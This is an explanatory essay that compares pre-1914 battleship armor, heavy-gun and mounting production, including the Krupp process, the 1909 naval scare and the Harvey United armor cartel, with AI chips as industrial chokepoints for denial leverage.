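# Armor, heavy guns and battleship yards compared with AI chips as industrial chokepoints

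## What did it take to build a battleship, and what is a chokepoint?

From about 1860 until the Second World War, the battleship was the largest and most expensive type of warship. It carried heavy guns in revolving turrets, with thick steel armor over the guns, magazines and engines. In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a turbine-driven ship whose main guns were all 12-inch. Other navies copied the design, and such ships became known as "dreadnoughts". The term "capital ship" covers both battleships and battlecruisers, which had guns of similar size but gave up some armor for speed.

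Before 1914 only a few firms, among them Vickers and Armstrong in Britain, Krupp in Germany and Bethlehem in the United States, could make the heaviest armor and guns. In theory this gave their home governments leverage over any navy that had to buy abroad. Production of AI chips is similarly concentrated today, and the United States has used this to restrict sales to China. How useful such leverage is depends a good deal on which parts are hard to make, how long they take to make, and what it would cost someone else to start making them.

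### From order to completion

HMS Iron Duke was a typical large dreadnought of its day, with ten 13.5-inch guns in five twin turrets. The Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy, ordered it in 1911, according to MaritimeQuest's *HMS Iron Duke*. Portsmouth Dockyard laid the keel on January 12, 1912, on a slipway, the sloping berth where a yard builds and launches a hull. The yard launched the hull nine months later. During the next and longest stage, fitting out, workers installed machinery, armor and turrets while the ship was afloat. Sea trials began on November 25, 1913, according to Hampshire Prints' *HMS Iron Duke (1912)*, and the ship entered service in March 1914. Royal Museums Greenwich's *HMS Iron Duke (1912); Warship; Battleship* gives the cost as £1,945,824.

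Navypedia's dates for the four ships of the class allow a rough test of what determined the pace of construction. The month counts in the table are calculated from those dates.

| Ship | Builder | Keel laid | Launched | Completed | Months on slipway | Months, keel to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Duke | Portsmouth Dockyard | Jan 1912 | Oct 1912 | Mar 1914 | 9 | 26 |
| Marlborough | Devonport Dockyard | Jan 1912 | Oct 1912 | Jun 1914 | 9 | 28–29 |
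| Benbow | Beardmore | May 1912 | Nov 1913 | Oct 1914 | 17½ | 28–29 |
| Emperor of India | Vickers | May 1912 | Nov 1913 | Nov 1914 | 18 | 29–30 |

The two private yards kept their hulls on the slipway twice as long as the government dockyards did, but total building time was nearly the same. Four ships are a small sample, and the outbreak of war in August 1914 may have hurried the last two. Still, we would expect this pattern if the finishing date depended on something other than the hull.

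People at the time thought so too. In January 1913 a member of Parliament asked how many of the largest ships Britain could have on the slips at once. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, answered that there were about twenty suitable slips. He added that the rate of completion depended chiefly on guns, gun mountings (the turret machinery that carries, turns, elevates and loads a heavy gun) and armor, according to Hansard (1913), the official record of debates. The historian Seligmann writes in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that in the dreadnought era the heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than the ship that would carry them.

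The Admiralty therefore ordered mountings early. In October 1909 Churchill's predecessor, Reginald McKenna, told the Commons that the navy had already provisionally ordered the mountings for one of four ships whose keels it would lay around April 1910 (Hansard, 1909). He wanted all four finished by March 1912, some 29 months after he spoke and about 23 months after the keels were to be laid. This was ambitious by the standards of the time. The Dominion's *Building Battleships* (1910), a New Zealand newspaper article based on figures from the British journal *Engineering*, records that Vickers completed HMS Vanguard 23 months after laying the keel, while comparable ships took 26 to about 28 months. It treats 27 months as the least a planner should allow.

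Labor on the hull also limited how fast a battleship could be built. Another New Zealand digest of British figures, the Kaipara and Waitemata Echo's *Building a Battleship* (1914), puts an Iron Duke at 7.2 million man-hours, not counting the engines. That is about 2,800 men working for one year, at the article's assumed 2,600 hours per man (the newspaper printed two years, which its own figures do not support). Only about 2,000 men could work on a ship without getting in each other's way, so the hull needed at least about seventeen months, however many workers the yard hired. For the slower items, the Pelorus Guardian and Miners' Advocate's *Building a Battleship* (1917) gives nearly three months for a single armor plate and up to two years for the mountings of the big guns.

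### Armor

Hard steel breaks up a shell but tends to crack, so face-hardened armor plates had a very hard front and a back of tougher steel, which holds together but lets more of the shell through. The American inventor H. A. Harvey developed the first successful process for making them around 1890, and Krupp improved on it about 1893. According to a 1937 United States Navy manual reprinted in Smith's *Introduction to the Development of Warship Armour*, 11.9 inches of Krupp armor gave the same protection as 13 inches of Harvey armor or about 15.5 inches of nickel steel. The manual's other ratios imply that wrought iron would have had to be about 20 inches thick. A navy without access to the Krupp process could still armor a ship, but the armor had to be heavier or protect less.

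The manual describes 1930s practice, which followed the same principle as in 1912 but used heavier pieces than most ships of that year needed. Steelmakers melted the raw materials in an open-hearth furnace and cast an alloy with roughly 4 percent nickel for toughness and 2 percent chromium for hardness. The ingot for one plate of the side belt was 26 inches thick and weighed about 200,000 pounds. They stripped it from the mold while hot, reheated it and squeezed it under a hydraulic press to about a third of its thickness, then cut away the part where impurities had collected. They then annealed the steel, reheating and cooling it slowly to relieve the strains.

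The makers then carburized the plate by heating it in a furnace with its face against a carbon-rich material, so that the steel absorbed carbon through that face. This took 10 to 14 days for a large forging. The press then brought the plate nearly to its final thickness, and after further heat treatment and rough machining the makers bent it to the curve of the ship.

Krupp's particular contribution was the hardening step, which depended on timing. Sudden cooling with water makes steel very hard if the steel is above a critical temperature, but hardly changes it otherwise. Workers packed the plate in clay or loam with only the face exposed, then heated the face fast. Once the steel was above the critical temperature to a depth of 30 to 40 percent of the plate's thickness, they pulled the plate out and sprayed it with water, first on the face and a moment later on both sides so that it would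 not warp. After that they could only straighten the plate and machine it to size.

Some of this knowledge came from mishaps. Marine Review's *Evolution of Armor Plate* (1900) summarizes Rear Admiral Charles O'Neil's account of the first American trial of Harvey's method, in January 1891. After about 100 hours of heat, the sand, tiles and brick had fused into a solid mass around the plate. Two yoke of oxen could not move it, and a large crew spent five hours dragging it out. The cooling water then made the plate curl up like a saucer. Later furnaces had iron cars to carry the plates, and crews learned to spray both sides.

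Finally, inspectors tested the armor with gunfire. They sorted finished plates into groups of 600 to 1,200 tons, took one plate from each group to a proving ground, and fired two large armor-piercing shells at it at set speeds. If the plate failed, the whole group went back for retreatment. An armor industry therefore needed access to a firing range with heavy guns and first-rate shells to know whether its plates were any good.

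### Guns and mountings

A heavy gun began as an ingot too. The ingot for the barrel of a 12-inch gun weighed over 40 tons, according to Cassell and Company's *Britain at Work* (1902), which describes the process at Armstrong's works. The gunmakers bored a hole through it and drew it out to three or four times its length under a press of up to 6,000 tons. They rough-turned it in a lathe, hardened it in oil, and bored it again to within a fraction of an inch of its final diameter. A broken tool at that stage ruined a barrel worth £2,000 to £3,000, according to the same book. The gunmakers then added the outer layers, which were steel tubes shrunk over the barrel and, in British heavy guns of this period, miles of tightly wound steel ribbon. American gunmakers allowed an error of a thousandth of an inch in turning the surfaces, according to Scientific American's *Advanced Gun Technology, 1915*.

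A 12-inch gun took ten to twelve months to make, according to the 1902 book. *Inside an Armament Factory*, a wartime newspaper article on Papers Past, gives over twelve months for a 13.5-inch gun. The article's engineering figures are often unreliable, but this one is consistent with the book's. Iron Duke's guns were 52 feet long and weighed about 75 tons each without the breech. NavWeaps lists their price as £17,270 each.

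The mountings were even harder to build. Navy General Board, a naval history site, uses the surviving contracts to describe the twin 12-inch mounting of Dreadnought and the ships that followed. The turret rollers had to match the plan to within 0.002 inch. The guns stuck out of the front, yet the whole revolving structure had to balance within four inches of the center of rotation. With guns and armor in place, it weighed more than 430 tons. The makers assembled each mounting in a pit below the shop floor and later rebuilt it inside the ship. In a 1910 order for two battlecruisers, each mounting cost £51,898, about two and a half times the price of the two guns it held.

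### Plant without other customers

Shipyards could build liners and freighters when naval orders ran out, but most armor-making equipment had no other use. A large press could also forge propeller shafts, while the carburizing furnaces and hardening pits for foot-thick plates were useful only for making armor, which was sold to navies. The pits for gun mountings and the lathes for 50-foot barrels were similarly limited to naval work.

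*Armor Plate for the Navy*, an American pamphlet from the late 1890s, shows how this affected the economics of making armor. It sided with the makers in a dispute with Congress over prices, so its complaints need some discounting, but its figures are based largely on official inquiries. An armor plant cost about $3 million and produced barely 2,000 tons a year. Maintenance, at 10 percent of the plant's cost a year, added $150 a ton, compared with $196 for labor and materials. Equipment also became obsolete quickly. At the Navy's suggestion, Bethlehem installed a 125-ton hammer, the largest in the world, then replaced it with a 14,000-ton press after less than three years' use. Carnegie's steel company declined the government's first request to make armor, in 1890, because it saw no profit in the business, and agreed only after an appeal from the President.

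Private firms had little reason to enter the market unless a government promised orders, and most governments did not order enough ships to support many plants. This kept the number of suppliers small, but it also meant that a government willing to pay could create a new one.

### Chokepoint and denial leverage

A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can decide who gets the product. A slow stage is not necessarily a chokepoint. Mountings delayed battleships in Germany as well as in Britain, and Seligmann quotes Britain's director of naval intelligence as saying that guns and mountings had been the only limit on German building. But Britain could not withhold them from Germany, because Krupp made them at Essen. For a navy without a domestic maker, the same equipment was a chokepoint.

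Denial leverage is the power to weaken or bargain with a rival by refusing to supply something the rival cannot soon make or buy elsewhere. It depends on four conditions.

1. The target cannot make the item. Owning machines does not settle this. In April 1909 McKenna told Parliament, in Hansard (1909), that a newcomer, the Coventry Ordnance Works, had all the plant it needed for the largest mountings. The Admiralty barred Coventry from seeking technical help from the established makers, and according to NavWeaps an official manual called the gun-loading cages in its first design heavy and clumsy. The mountings nevertheless went to sea, in Benbow among other ships.
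2. The suppliers are few and act together. One firm willing to sell, with a government willing to let it, is enough to undo everyone else's refusal.
3. Replacement is slow. The delay has to outlast the quarrel. Krupp's process dates from about 1893, and by October 1898 two American companies that already made armor had acquired the rights and tested their first plates. A country starting without a steel industry would have needed much longer.
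4. Existing stocks do not suffice. A finished battleship is itself a stock of armor and guns, good for many years. Barrels did wear out, after about 220 full rounds in Iron Duke's case, but navies bought spares: the 1910 order included three extra guns for every eight mounted.

Chokepoints are a matter of degree. A refusal to supply that delays the target by two years and adds greatly to its expenses may be worthwhile if war is likely within that time, but is worth very little otherwise.

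Under a policy of denial, a supplier refuses to sell but keeps building for itself, and the target has every reason to build its own plant. Under a treaty that caps all parties, the best-equipped one holds back as well. Concentrated industry may still matter under a treaty, because it makes cheating easier to detect. If a heavy gun mounting takes two years to build and needs a pit in one of a few known works, a government that means to exceed its quota has to begin early, in a place its rivals can watch. The same armor works or gun shop could therefore be useful to a treaty even if it is a poor means of denial.

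The great naval powers made three such treaties. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty on February 6, 1922, and the London Naval Treaty on April 22, 1930, and the limits in both expired at the end of 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed the third, the Second London Naval Treaty, without Japan on March 25, 1936.

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed to do a vast number of simple multiplications and additions at once. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers or more, and training means adjusting them repeatedly while computers run huge quantities of text and other data through the model. Training one of the largest models would take a single chip centuries, so developers link tens of thousands of chips or more in data centers to finish in months. They need more chips to run the finished model for users.

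## Which firms could make armor, heavy guns and battleship hulls before 1914?

By 1914 all eight leading naval powers were building dreadnoughts in their own yards. Each had at least one domestic maker at every stage of production (armor, heavy guns, gun mountings and hulls), and at some stages only one. In the table, "(state)" marks a government arsenal or dockyard, and the other entries are private firms. For countries other than Britain and Germany, the table lists the main makers that naval histories usually name, so it may omit smaller producers.

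| Country | Armor | Heavy guns | Gun mountings | Capital-ship hulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Vickers; Armstrong; John Brown; Cammell Laird; Beardmore | Armstrong; Vickers; Coventry Ordnance Works; Beardmore; Woolwich (state) | Armstrong; Vickers; Coventry Ordnance Works | Portsmouth and Devonport (state); Vickers; Armstrong; John Brown; Beardmore; several others |
| Germany | Krupp; Dillinger | Krupp | Krupp | Wilhelmshaven and Kiel (state); Krupp's Germania yard; Blohm & Voss; Vulcan; Schichau; Weser; Howaldt |
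| United States | Bethlehem; Carnegie; Midvale | Naval Gun Factory, Washington (state); Bethlehem; Midvale | Naval Gun Factory (state); Bethlehem | New York Navy Yard (state); Newport News; New York Shipbuilding; Fore River; Cramp |
| France | Schneider; Saint-Chamond; Châtillon-Commentry; Marrel | Ruelle (state); Schneider; Saint-Chamond | Schneider; Saint-Chamond | Brest and Lorient (state); La Seyne; Saint-Nazaire yards |
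| Italy | Terni | Armstrong's Pozzuoli works; Vickers-Terni | Armstrong's Pozzuoli works; Vickers-Terni | Castellammare and La Spezia (state); Ansaldo; Odero |
| Austria-Hungary | Witkowitz | Skoda | Skoda | Stabilimento Tecnico, Trieste; Danubius, Fiume |
| Russia | Izhora (state); Mariupol | Obukhov (state) | Metal Works, St. Petersburg; Putilov | Baltic and Admiralty works (state); two yards at Nikolaev |
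| Japan | Kure (state) | Kure (state); Japan Steel Works | Kure (state) | Kure and Yokosuka (state); Mitsubishi; Kawasaki |

A few of these domestic makers were wholly or partly British-owned. Armstrong owned the works at Pozzuoli, near Naples, and Vickers was a partner in Vickers-Terni. Both held shares in Japan Steel Works.

Hulls usually had more makers than armor or heavy guns. *The Origins of German Seapower* (Weir, 1982) reports that Germany had 23 private shipyards in 1899, six of which became the navy's main private builders. They competed hard for orders. Hoping to win battleship contracts, Weser of Bremen expanded so fast between 1900 and 1907 that it nearly went bankrupt. The navy also looked for rivals to Krupp and found several, including Skoda in Austria-Hungary, for every kind of naval steel except armor plate.

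The annual armor output these plants could achieve is harder to establish. The American pamphlet's figure of barely 2,000 tons is for a single plant in the 1890s, and governments were reluctant to discuss capacity. When a member of Parliament asked in 1910 how many heavy mountings each British maker could produce, McKenna named the three firms but said it would not be proper to give his opinion of their capacity (Hansard).

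### Vickers and Armstrong

Vickers, a Sheffield steelmaker, entered the arms business in 1888. It later bought a shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness for £425,000 and the gunmaker Maxim-Nordenfelt for about £1.35 million, according to *Brothers in Arms?*, a campaign group's history on the site Arming All Sides that draws on business historians. Vickers could then build a complete battleship, including the hull, engines, armor, guns and mountings. *Brothers in Arms?*, citing the historian Kenneth Warren, claims that no other firm in the world could do this by 1896. That date is probably a year or so too early, since the purchase of the Barrow yard is usually dated to 1897 (the site gives 1889).

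Armstrong, at Elswick on the River Tyne, was the older firm and the leading British arms maker until the late 1890s. It absorbed a rival, Whitworth, in 1897. A German navy report of 1899, summarized by Weir, includes both Armstrong and Vickers among the few firms that had mastered Harvey nickel-steel armor, so by then Armstrong too covered every stage in the table. Vickers had overtaken it in capital by 1905, with £7.4 million to Armstrong's £5.3 million, but Armstrong still employed 26,561 people in 1913.

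Armstrong and Vickers held their strongest position in gun mountings. The government's own dockyards built many of Britain's battleships, but as of April 1909 the Admiralty had bought 12-inch mountings only from these two firms, as McKenna told the Commons (Hansard). A dockyard with a free slipway and a full workforce could therefore still have to wait for one of them to supply the mountings.

The Admiralty and the War Office, which bought the army's guns, wanted an alternative to Armstrong and Vickers. They encouraged a group of armor makers and shipbuilders, including John Brown, Cammell Laird and Fairfield, to set up the Coventry Ordnance Works in 1905. Armstrong and Vickers campaigned together to keep Coventry out and, according to Arming All Sides, reportedly cut their prices for army guns. Although Coventry had the backing of large companies and a sympathetic government, and Britain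 had many skilled engineers, it still had no order for battleship mountings four years later.

### Krupp and Bethlehem

Krupp covered much the same range as Vickers but had a far stronger position at home. It made all the heavy guns for Germany's battleships and, with the Dillinger works in the Saar, almost all the armor. Dillinger understood armor as well as Krupp did, but Weir writes that only Krupp could make it in the quantity the navy needed. Krupp also took over the Germania shipyard at Kiel between 1896 and 1902. By 1905 Krupp employed more than 50,000 people.

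Germany had built up this industry quickly. Before 1876 the navy got its armor from Britain, and Krupp began making armor plate only after the navy invited it to in 1890. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy's administration from 1897, distrusted Krupp and looked for competitors where he could, but had no alternative to it for heavy guns.

Even Krupp could not supply one important part of a modern battleship, the steam turbine. It was a British invention, and the Parsons company owned the best design. German naval officials worried that parts and technical help might stop in wartime, and in 1906 they asked Krupp to develop an alternative. Weir records that the effort failed. Two of the four König-class dreadnoughts, begun in 1911 and 1912, used Parsons turbines, although a Parsons subsidiary made the turbines in Germany.

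Bethlehem Steel, in Pennsylvania, was a narrower business than Krupp. It made armor and heavy guns, and sold gun forgings for others to finish. It had no yard that built dreadnoughts until 1913, when it bought Fore River, near Boston. Carnegie and later Midvale competed with it in armor, and the US Navy finished and assembled guns at its own factory in Washington. The American government therefore depended much less on Bethlehem than the German government did on Krupp.

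### The naval scare of 1909

British naval policy before 1909 relied on the assumption that if a rival ordered more battleships, Britain could wait for proof, order a larger number and still finish first. During the winter of 1908–09, the government came to fear that Krupp's growth had made this untrue.

The Admiralty had known for some time that Germany could build plenty of hulls. In October 1906 Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, estimated that German yards working at full capacity could complete nine of the largest battleships, three battlecruisers and more than a hundred smaller vessels in two years and nine months. According to Seligmann, the estimate caused little alarm because the extra hulls would have had to wait for their guns and mountings.

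The Admiralty commissioned Dreadnought only 17 months after first ordering materials. Even for this ship, it had ordered the gun mountings about six months before the materials, as McKenna told the Commons in March 1909 (Hansard). The Admiralty therefore tried to estimate how fast Krupp could make mountings in order to judge how fast Germany could build.

H. H. Mulliner, the managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, wrote on May 11, 1906, that Krupp was greatly enlarging its works at Essen and had installed machinery that could only be for more heavy guns and mountings. His letter reached the Admiralty through the War Office. A newspaper report on Papers Past summarizes a letter of the same date, evidently his. According to that summary, the extensions would allow Krupp to produce far more than the whole of Britain could.

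Mulliner had an obvious interest in the matter. His new gun plant was idle for lack of orders (Arming All Sides, *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*). The senior officer in charge of the navy's shipbuilding asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source".

The Admiralty had sources on Krupp's expansion. Dumas visited Essen in September 1906 and again in August 1907, when he learned that Krupp was building two workshops of 22,000 square meters each for German government orders alone. In January 1908 naval intelligence heard that Krupp had ordered a 4,000-ton forging press from a British toolmaker, Davy Brothers of Sheffield. When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, the director of naval intelligence, Captain Edmond Slade, noted that Mulliner only confirmed information the Admiralty already had.

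Slade concluded that once Krupp's new plant was working, Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish each in two and a half to three years. Two months earlier, an internal Admiralty report had put Britain's maximum at six a year, delivered two years after the order.

Slade's figure looks much too high compared with a later one. According to a note in Seligmann, Krupp could make four heavy guns a month in 1914, or 48 a year, enough to arm four ships with twelve guns each or nearly five with ten. Eight or nine such ships would have needed 80 to 108 guns. The comparison is rough because the note does not define a heavy gun, but if the 48 included any army guns, the shortfall was even larger.

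The scare arose from early contracts as well as capacity. In the autumn of 1908 the German navy promised contracts for two ships of the 1909 program several months early, one to Schichau in Danzig and one to Blohm & Voss in Hamburg. Dumas's successor, Captain Herbert Heath, reported this to London. The Admiralty then turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who was by then a senior manager at Vickers and often gathered intelligence on business trips. He went to Danzig around the end of February 1909. Schichau refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of the yard and saw that work had begun on a battleship's keel, weeks before the official contract date of April 1.

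Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, roughly what all the main British arms firms together used in a year. At 4 percent nickel, that was enough for about 25,000 tons of armor steel before waste. But Krupp also used nickel in guns and may have been buying for stock, so the purchase is weak evidence of how much armor it could finish.

Under the published German program, 13 dreadnoughts (counting battlecruisers) would be complete by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty now expected 17 and thought 21 possible, while Britain would have 18. In March 1909 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told the Commons that Britain had lost its advantage in building speed because Germany had expanded its shipbuilding and its production of mountings and turrets, according to a press report on Papers Past. The Spectator (1909) reported that Arthur Lee, an opposition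 member, claimed Krupp had greater resources for making armor, guns and mountings than all the great British firms combined.

The Admiralty was already convinced of the German acceleration when Mulliner met ministers at Downing Street on March 3. The junior Sea Lords, the naval officers on its governing board, had signed a statement on January 15 vouching for it. Arming All Sides argues that the March meeting strongly influenced what followed, and Mulliner's visit may have helped persuade the politicians.

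The government responded by expanding industry as well as the fleet. After discussions with the Admiralty, Armstrong and Vickers agreed in February 1909 to extend their mounting plant. In July Parliament approved four dreadnoughts in addition to the four already planned for that year. Coventry finally received a conditional order for mountings on August 20 (Hansard). Its manager, Mulliner, had lobbied so openly that he had become an embarrassment, and the firm replaced him with a rear admiral.

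Germany had ten dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, according to Seligmann. Arming All Sides gives nine in March of that year. The counts may differ only because they were taken a few weeks apart. In March 1910 McKenna told the Commons that the official completion date for the two ships whose early contracts had started the scare, later named Oldenburg and Goeben, was April 8, 1912 (Hansard). A count at the end of March would have left both out.

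Arming All Sides treats Mulliner's claims as entirely false, which seems too harsh. Krupp had expanded, and Tirpitz admitted at the end of March 1909 that he had promised the two contracts early. He said he had done it to get a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after April 1, 1909, which was true. The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early, by a country with excellent gun shops, would also be finished early.

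German yards took 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship. Seligmann blames the navy's habit of changing designs during construction, its late inspections, and above all slow deliveries of armor. Krupp and Dillinger had no competitor, and the navy could do little to hurry them. Weir gives the navy more credit. He thinks it made progress with the two firms on price and quality, but he also records that they kept delivering late well into the 1900s. British intelligence had closely followed the growth of Krupp's gun and mounting shops for several years, but its surviving papers contain almost no sign that it knew German battleships were waiting for armor.

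## What did the armor makers' cartel control?

In the early 1900s, the German firms Krupp and Dillingen and ten British, French and American armor makers owned shares in a single company, Harvey United Steel. It licensed the best hardening processes and shared out some foreign orders, which made it a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit competition. Its members armored the fleets of four rival powers, so if any private body could have decided who got modern battleships, it was Harvey United.

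### Harvey United Steel

Harvey United Steel began as a way to sell patents. The *Memoir of Hayward Augustus Harvey* dates the test of the first English plate made by Harvey's process to November 1, 1892. The Harvey Steel Company of Great Britain followed in January 1893 and the Harvey Continental Steel Company in July 1894. The two merged as Harvey United Steel in 1901, according to Grace's Guide's *Harvey United Steel Co*. The new company owned the patents, while its members owned the furnaces. Its capital was only £112,500, according to Scripoworld's *Harvey United Steel Company Ltd*, a share dealer's listing.

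Corker (2016), in *The Business and Technology of the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1900-1930*, lists the cartel's members as Vickers, Armstrong, John Brown, Cammell and (from 1902) Beardmore in Britain; Krupp and Dillingen in Germany; Schneider, Saint-Chamond and Châtillon-Commentry in France; and Bethlehem and Carnegie in the United States. Albert Vickers chaired it. The members were 12 of the 19 armor makers listed earlier for the eight leading naval powers. The Russian, Japanese, Italian and Austrian works were outside the group, as were Marrel in France and Midvale in Pennsylvania.

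By the late 1890s the most important license was Krupp's, which Harvey Continental already sold. The U.S. Navy Department's *The Armor Question* set out the terms for the Senate in December 1899. A maker paid a fixed sum, then a royalty that the Navy understood to average $50 a ton. In return, Krupp trained the maker's staff at its works. The maker had to keep the details secret and, in America, could not agree to acceptance tests harsher than those in Europe. The limit on tests restrained competition in quality, because neither American firm could win an order by promising the U.S. Navy a plate that would pass a tougher test.

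Corker adds that licensees had to report any improvements to Krupp, and that the group's members divided up armor orders from countries that had no member. British makers paid Krupp £4 or £5 a ton (about $19 to $24), roughly half of what the American makers said they owed. John Brown paid no Harvey royalty because its armor manager, a retired army engineer named Tresidder, had patented a similar water-spray method in Britain one day before Harvey filed in the United States.

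The group probably fixed prices for outside countries, since it is hard to divide an order without also settling its price. It is more doubtful that it fixed prices for the members' own governments. In 1916 Bethlehem Steel published armor prices from just before the war, taken from an official American yearbook: $503 a ton in Britain, $490 in Germany and Japan, $460 in France and $425 in the United States. Bethlehem wanted to show that Americans paid little, but at least the British figure looks right. According to Corker, John Brown charged the Admiralty £101 a ton, or about $490, in 1910–11, against a production cost of £70. Differences this large are evidence against a single world price. They also suggest that having more makers did not reliably lower prices, since Britain had five and paid the most.

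The members also made narrower agreements. Before they joined forces with John Brown abroad, Vickers and Armstrong had agreed that whichever won a foreign order would pay the other 2 to 3 percent of the hull's cost and £6 to £10 per ton of armor. A confidential Vickers report said that without such payments competition would wipe out the profits. In 1901 the five British armor makers formed a syndicate to buy nickel jointly from the world's leading producer, and by 1908 Krupp and the other European members of Harvey United had joined it. This may be how Trevor Dawson of Vickers knew so precisely in early 1909 how much nickel Krupp was buying.

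The American firms left Harvey United in 1908, when they no longer saw any advantage in staying. The Harvey patents had expired in 1905, and Krupp's expired in 1909. Corker says Harvey United closed in 1912, but Grace's Guide lists it as a licensor in 1914, perhaps because it relied on an outdated directory.

In the 1930s campaigners called arms makers "merchants of death" and accused them of stirring up wars to sell weapons. A company that brought together Krupp, Vickers and Schneider suited this argument. The Senate Munitions Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) takes up the idea that the profit motive might help to cause wars, and gives profits of 42.7 to 57.9 percent on three Carnegie armor contracts. These figures came from the company, and the committee had not checked them. They are good evidence that armor could be very profitable, but they do not show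 whether its makers wanted war. Corker rejects the idea that a conspiracy led Britain to adopt Krupp armor, and attributes the choice to long deliberation by the Admiralty.

### How the Krupp process reached rival navies

The first important public trial of the Krupp process took place at Krupp's own range at Meppen on September 15, 1895. An 11.8-inch plate stopped three 12-inch shells, each fast enough to go through a Harvey plate of the same thickness. Vickers submitted a 6-inch Krupp plate to the Admiralty in March 1897, and John Brown submitted two in July. Carnegie's first plate followed in July 1898 and Bethlehem's that autumn. By December 1899, a little over four years after the Meppen trial, the U.S. Navy Department understood that Britain, Russia, Germany, Japan and France were all using Krupp armor, or having it made, for their latest ships.

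Krupp had commercial reasons to be so open. The Admiralty would never have ordered armor from a German firm, as Corker points out, but it did not mind British makers paying Krupp a royalty. Licensing was the only way for Krupp to earn anything from the world's largest navy.

Secrecy would not have lasted. The Navy's ordnance bureau thought that anyone could learn the details of the process easily, but that they were worth little without experience, which took time and a lot of money to acquire. Krupp's training therefore gave licensees a head start on the part that was hardest to copy, though they still had to pay for the plant. Between 1895 and 1901 John Brown added carburizing and hardening furnaces, a rolling mill, a 10,000-ton forging press and an 8,000-ton bending press. By 1903 it could make 10,000 tons of armor a year.

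Russia was one early beneficiary. In 1899 the Cramp yard in Philadelphia was building a battleship for the Russian navy with American-made Krupp armor. The US Navy had only Harvey armor on order for its own ships under construction, because Congress would not pay for anything better.

### What the US Navy paid

Congress had been arguing with the armor makers for years. The Navy's figures for its contracts through 1899, in dollars per ton of 2,240 pounds, show why the prices looked suspicious.

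| Contract year | Bethlehem | Carnegie |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 604.85 | – |
| 1890 | – | 574.00 |
| 1893 | 646.41 | 671.13 |
| 1896 | 547.96 | 552.50 |
| 1898 | 400.00 | 400.00 |
| 1899 | 400.00 | 400.00 |

The first public scandal, over quality, began in 1893, when a lawyer for four Carnegie workers offered to sell the company evidence that it was cheating on its armor contracts, according to American Heritage's *The Armor-plate Scandal* (2025). Henry Clay Frick, Carnegie's partner, sent him away. The lawyer went to the government, which promised the men a quarter of any fine. A board of inquiry found against the company after hearing only the informants. President Grover Cleveland reduced the penalty from 15 percent of the contract's value to 10 percent, or $140,484.94. Carnegie paid because the Navy was the only customer for the armor and might have canceled the contract.

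American Heritage takes the company's side throughout, arguing that blowholes, the small cavities left by uneven cooling, were unavoidable in the best armor, and that the plant's superintendent, Charles Schwab, patched them only to satisfy a foolish rule. The rule may well have been foolish, but Carnegie had signed a contract that allowed no blowholes, and Schwab made the patches when the inspectors were away.

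In about 1895 Bethlehem sold Russia 1,339 tons of armor at $249 a ton, less than half of what the US Navy was paying. In its 1916 defense Bethlehem Steel called these "small sample lots", which understates their size, since they came to nearly half of the roughly 2,830 tons on the US battleship Kearsarge. Bethlehem also said that a few months later it sold Russia another 1,137 tons at $524 a ton, and that this was more than the American government had ever paid it. The Navy's table contradicts that comparison, as it shows all of Bethlehem's contracts before 1898 above $524.

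Bethlehem's low price of $249 a ton does not necessarily mean that everything the US Navy paid above it was profit. By the makers' own figures, $249 covered labor, materials and about a third of the plant's upkeep, so selling at that price was better than leaving the plant idle. Bethlehem could afford to do so only as long as the Navy paid for the rest of the upkeep.

The best evidence of overcharging comes from the armor for Kearsarge and her sister ship Kentucky. The Navy ordered it in 1896, when no law limited the price. The last row of the table is calculated from the price that the same two firms accepted in June 1898 for the same kind of armor.

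| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armor | 5,873 tons at an average of $550.33 | $3,232,080 |
| Nickel, supplied by the government | 98 lb per ton at 28 cents per lb | $161,155 |
| Total | about $578 a ton | $3,393,235 |
| Same tonnage at the 1898 price | $400 a ton, nickel included | $2,349,200 |

The difference is about $1.04 million, or 31 percent. (The total leaves out a disputed Harvey royalty of $11.20 a ton, which the government might have owed in either case.) The makers accepted the $400 limit that Congress set in May 1898, though they had not discovered a cheaper process. Part of the old price may have gone to pay off new plants, but a good deal of it was evidently negotiable.

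Congress then went too far in March 1899, when it limited the price of armor for six more armored ships to $300 a ton. It also barred the Navy from ordering the ships' hulls until it had contracts for their armor. The Navy advertised in ten cities for 24,500 tons of armor for these ships and seven others. It received one bid, at $450 a ton, from a scrap dealer who had no plant for making armor.

Meanwhile the Navy had asked Bethlehem and Carnegie for their lowest price for Krupp armor. In February 1899 they replied within a day of each other, and both said $545. They had already given the Navy this figure in an interview, so the match does not prove a secret agreement, but neither firm tried to undercut the other. The Navy could account for $78 of the $145 increase over Harvey armor, including $45 in royalties. The makers attributed the rest to lower output, spoiled plates and harder machining.

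Even so, Krupp armor was a reasonable buy. An Alabama-class ship would have needed only 2,032 tons of Krupp armor for the same protection as 2,529 tons of Harvey plate. The Navy calculated that this would have cost 4 percent more, but the ship would have been almost 500 tons lighter.

Midvale, which was not in Harvey United, later brought real competition. In July 1906 it bid $346 a ton for the armor of two battleships, $70 to $95 below Bethlehem and Carnegie, according to Marine Review's *Armor Plate Contract* (1906). The other two offered to match it. The Navy gave Midvale half the work and each of the others a quarter, all at Midvale's price. Secretary of the Navy Charles Bonaparte explained that the losers would otherwise close their armor plants and leave the country with one supplier. He got a low price that year, but he showed all three firms that the lowest bidder would have to share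 the order with the losers.

### The identical bids and the government plant

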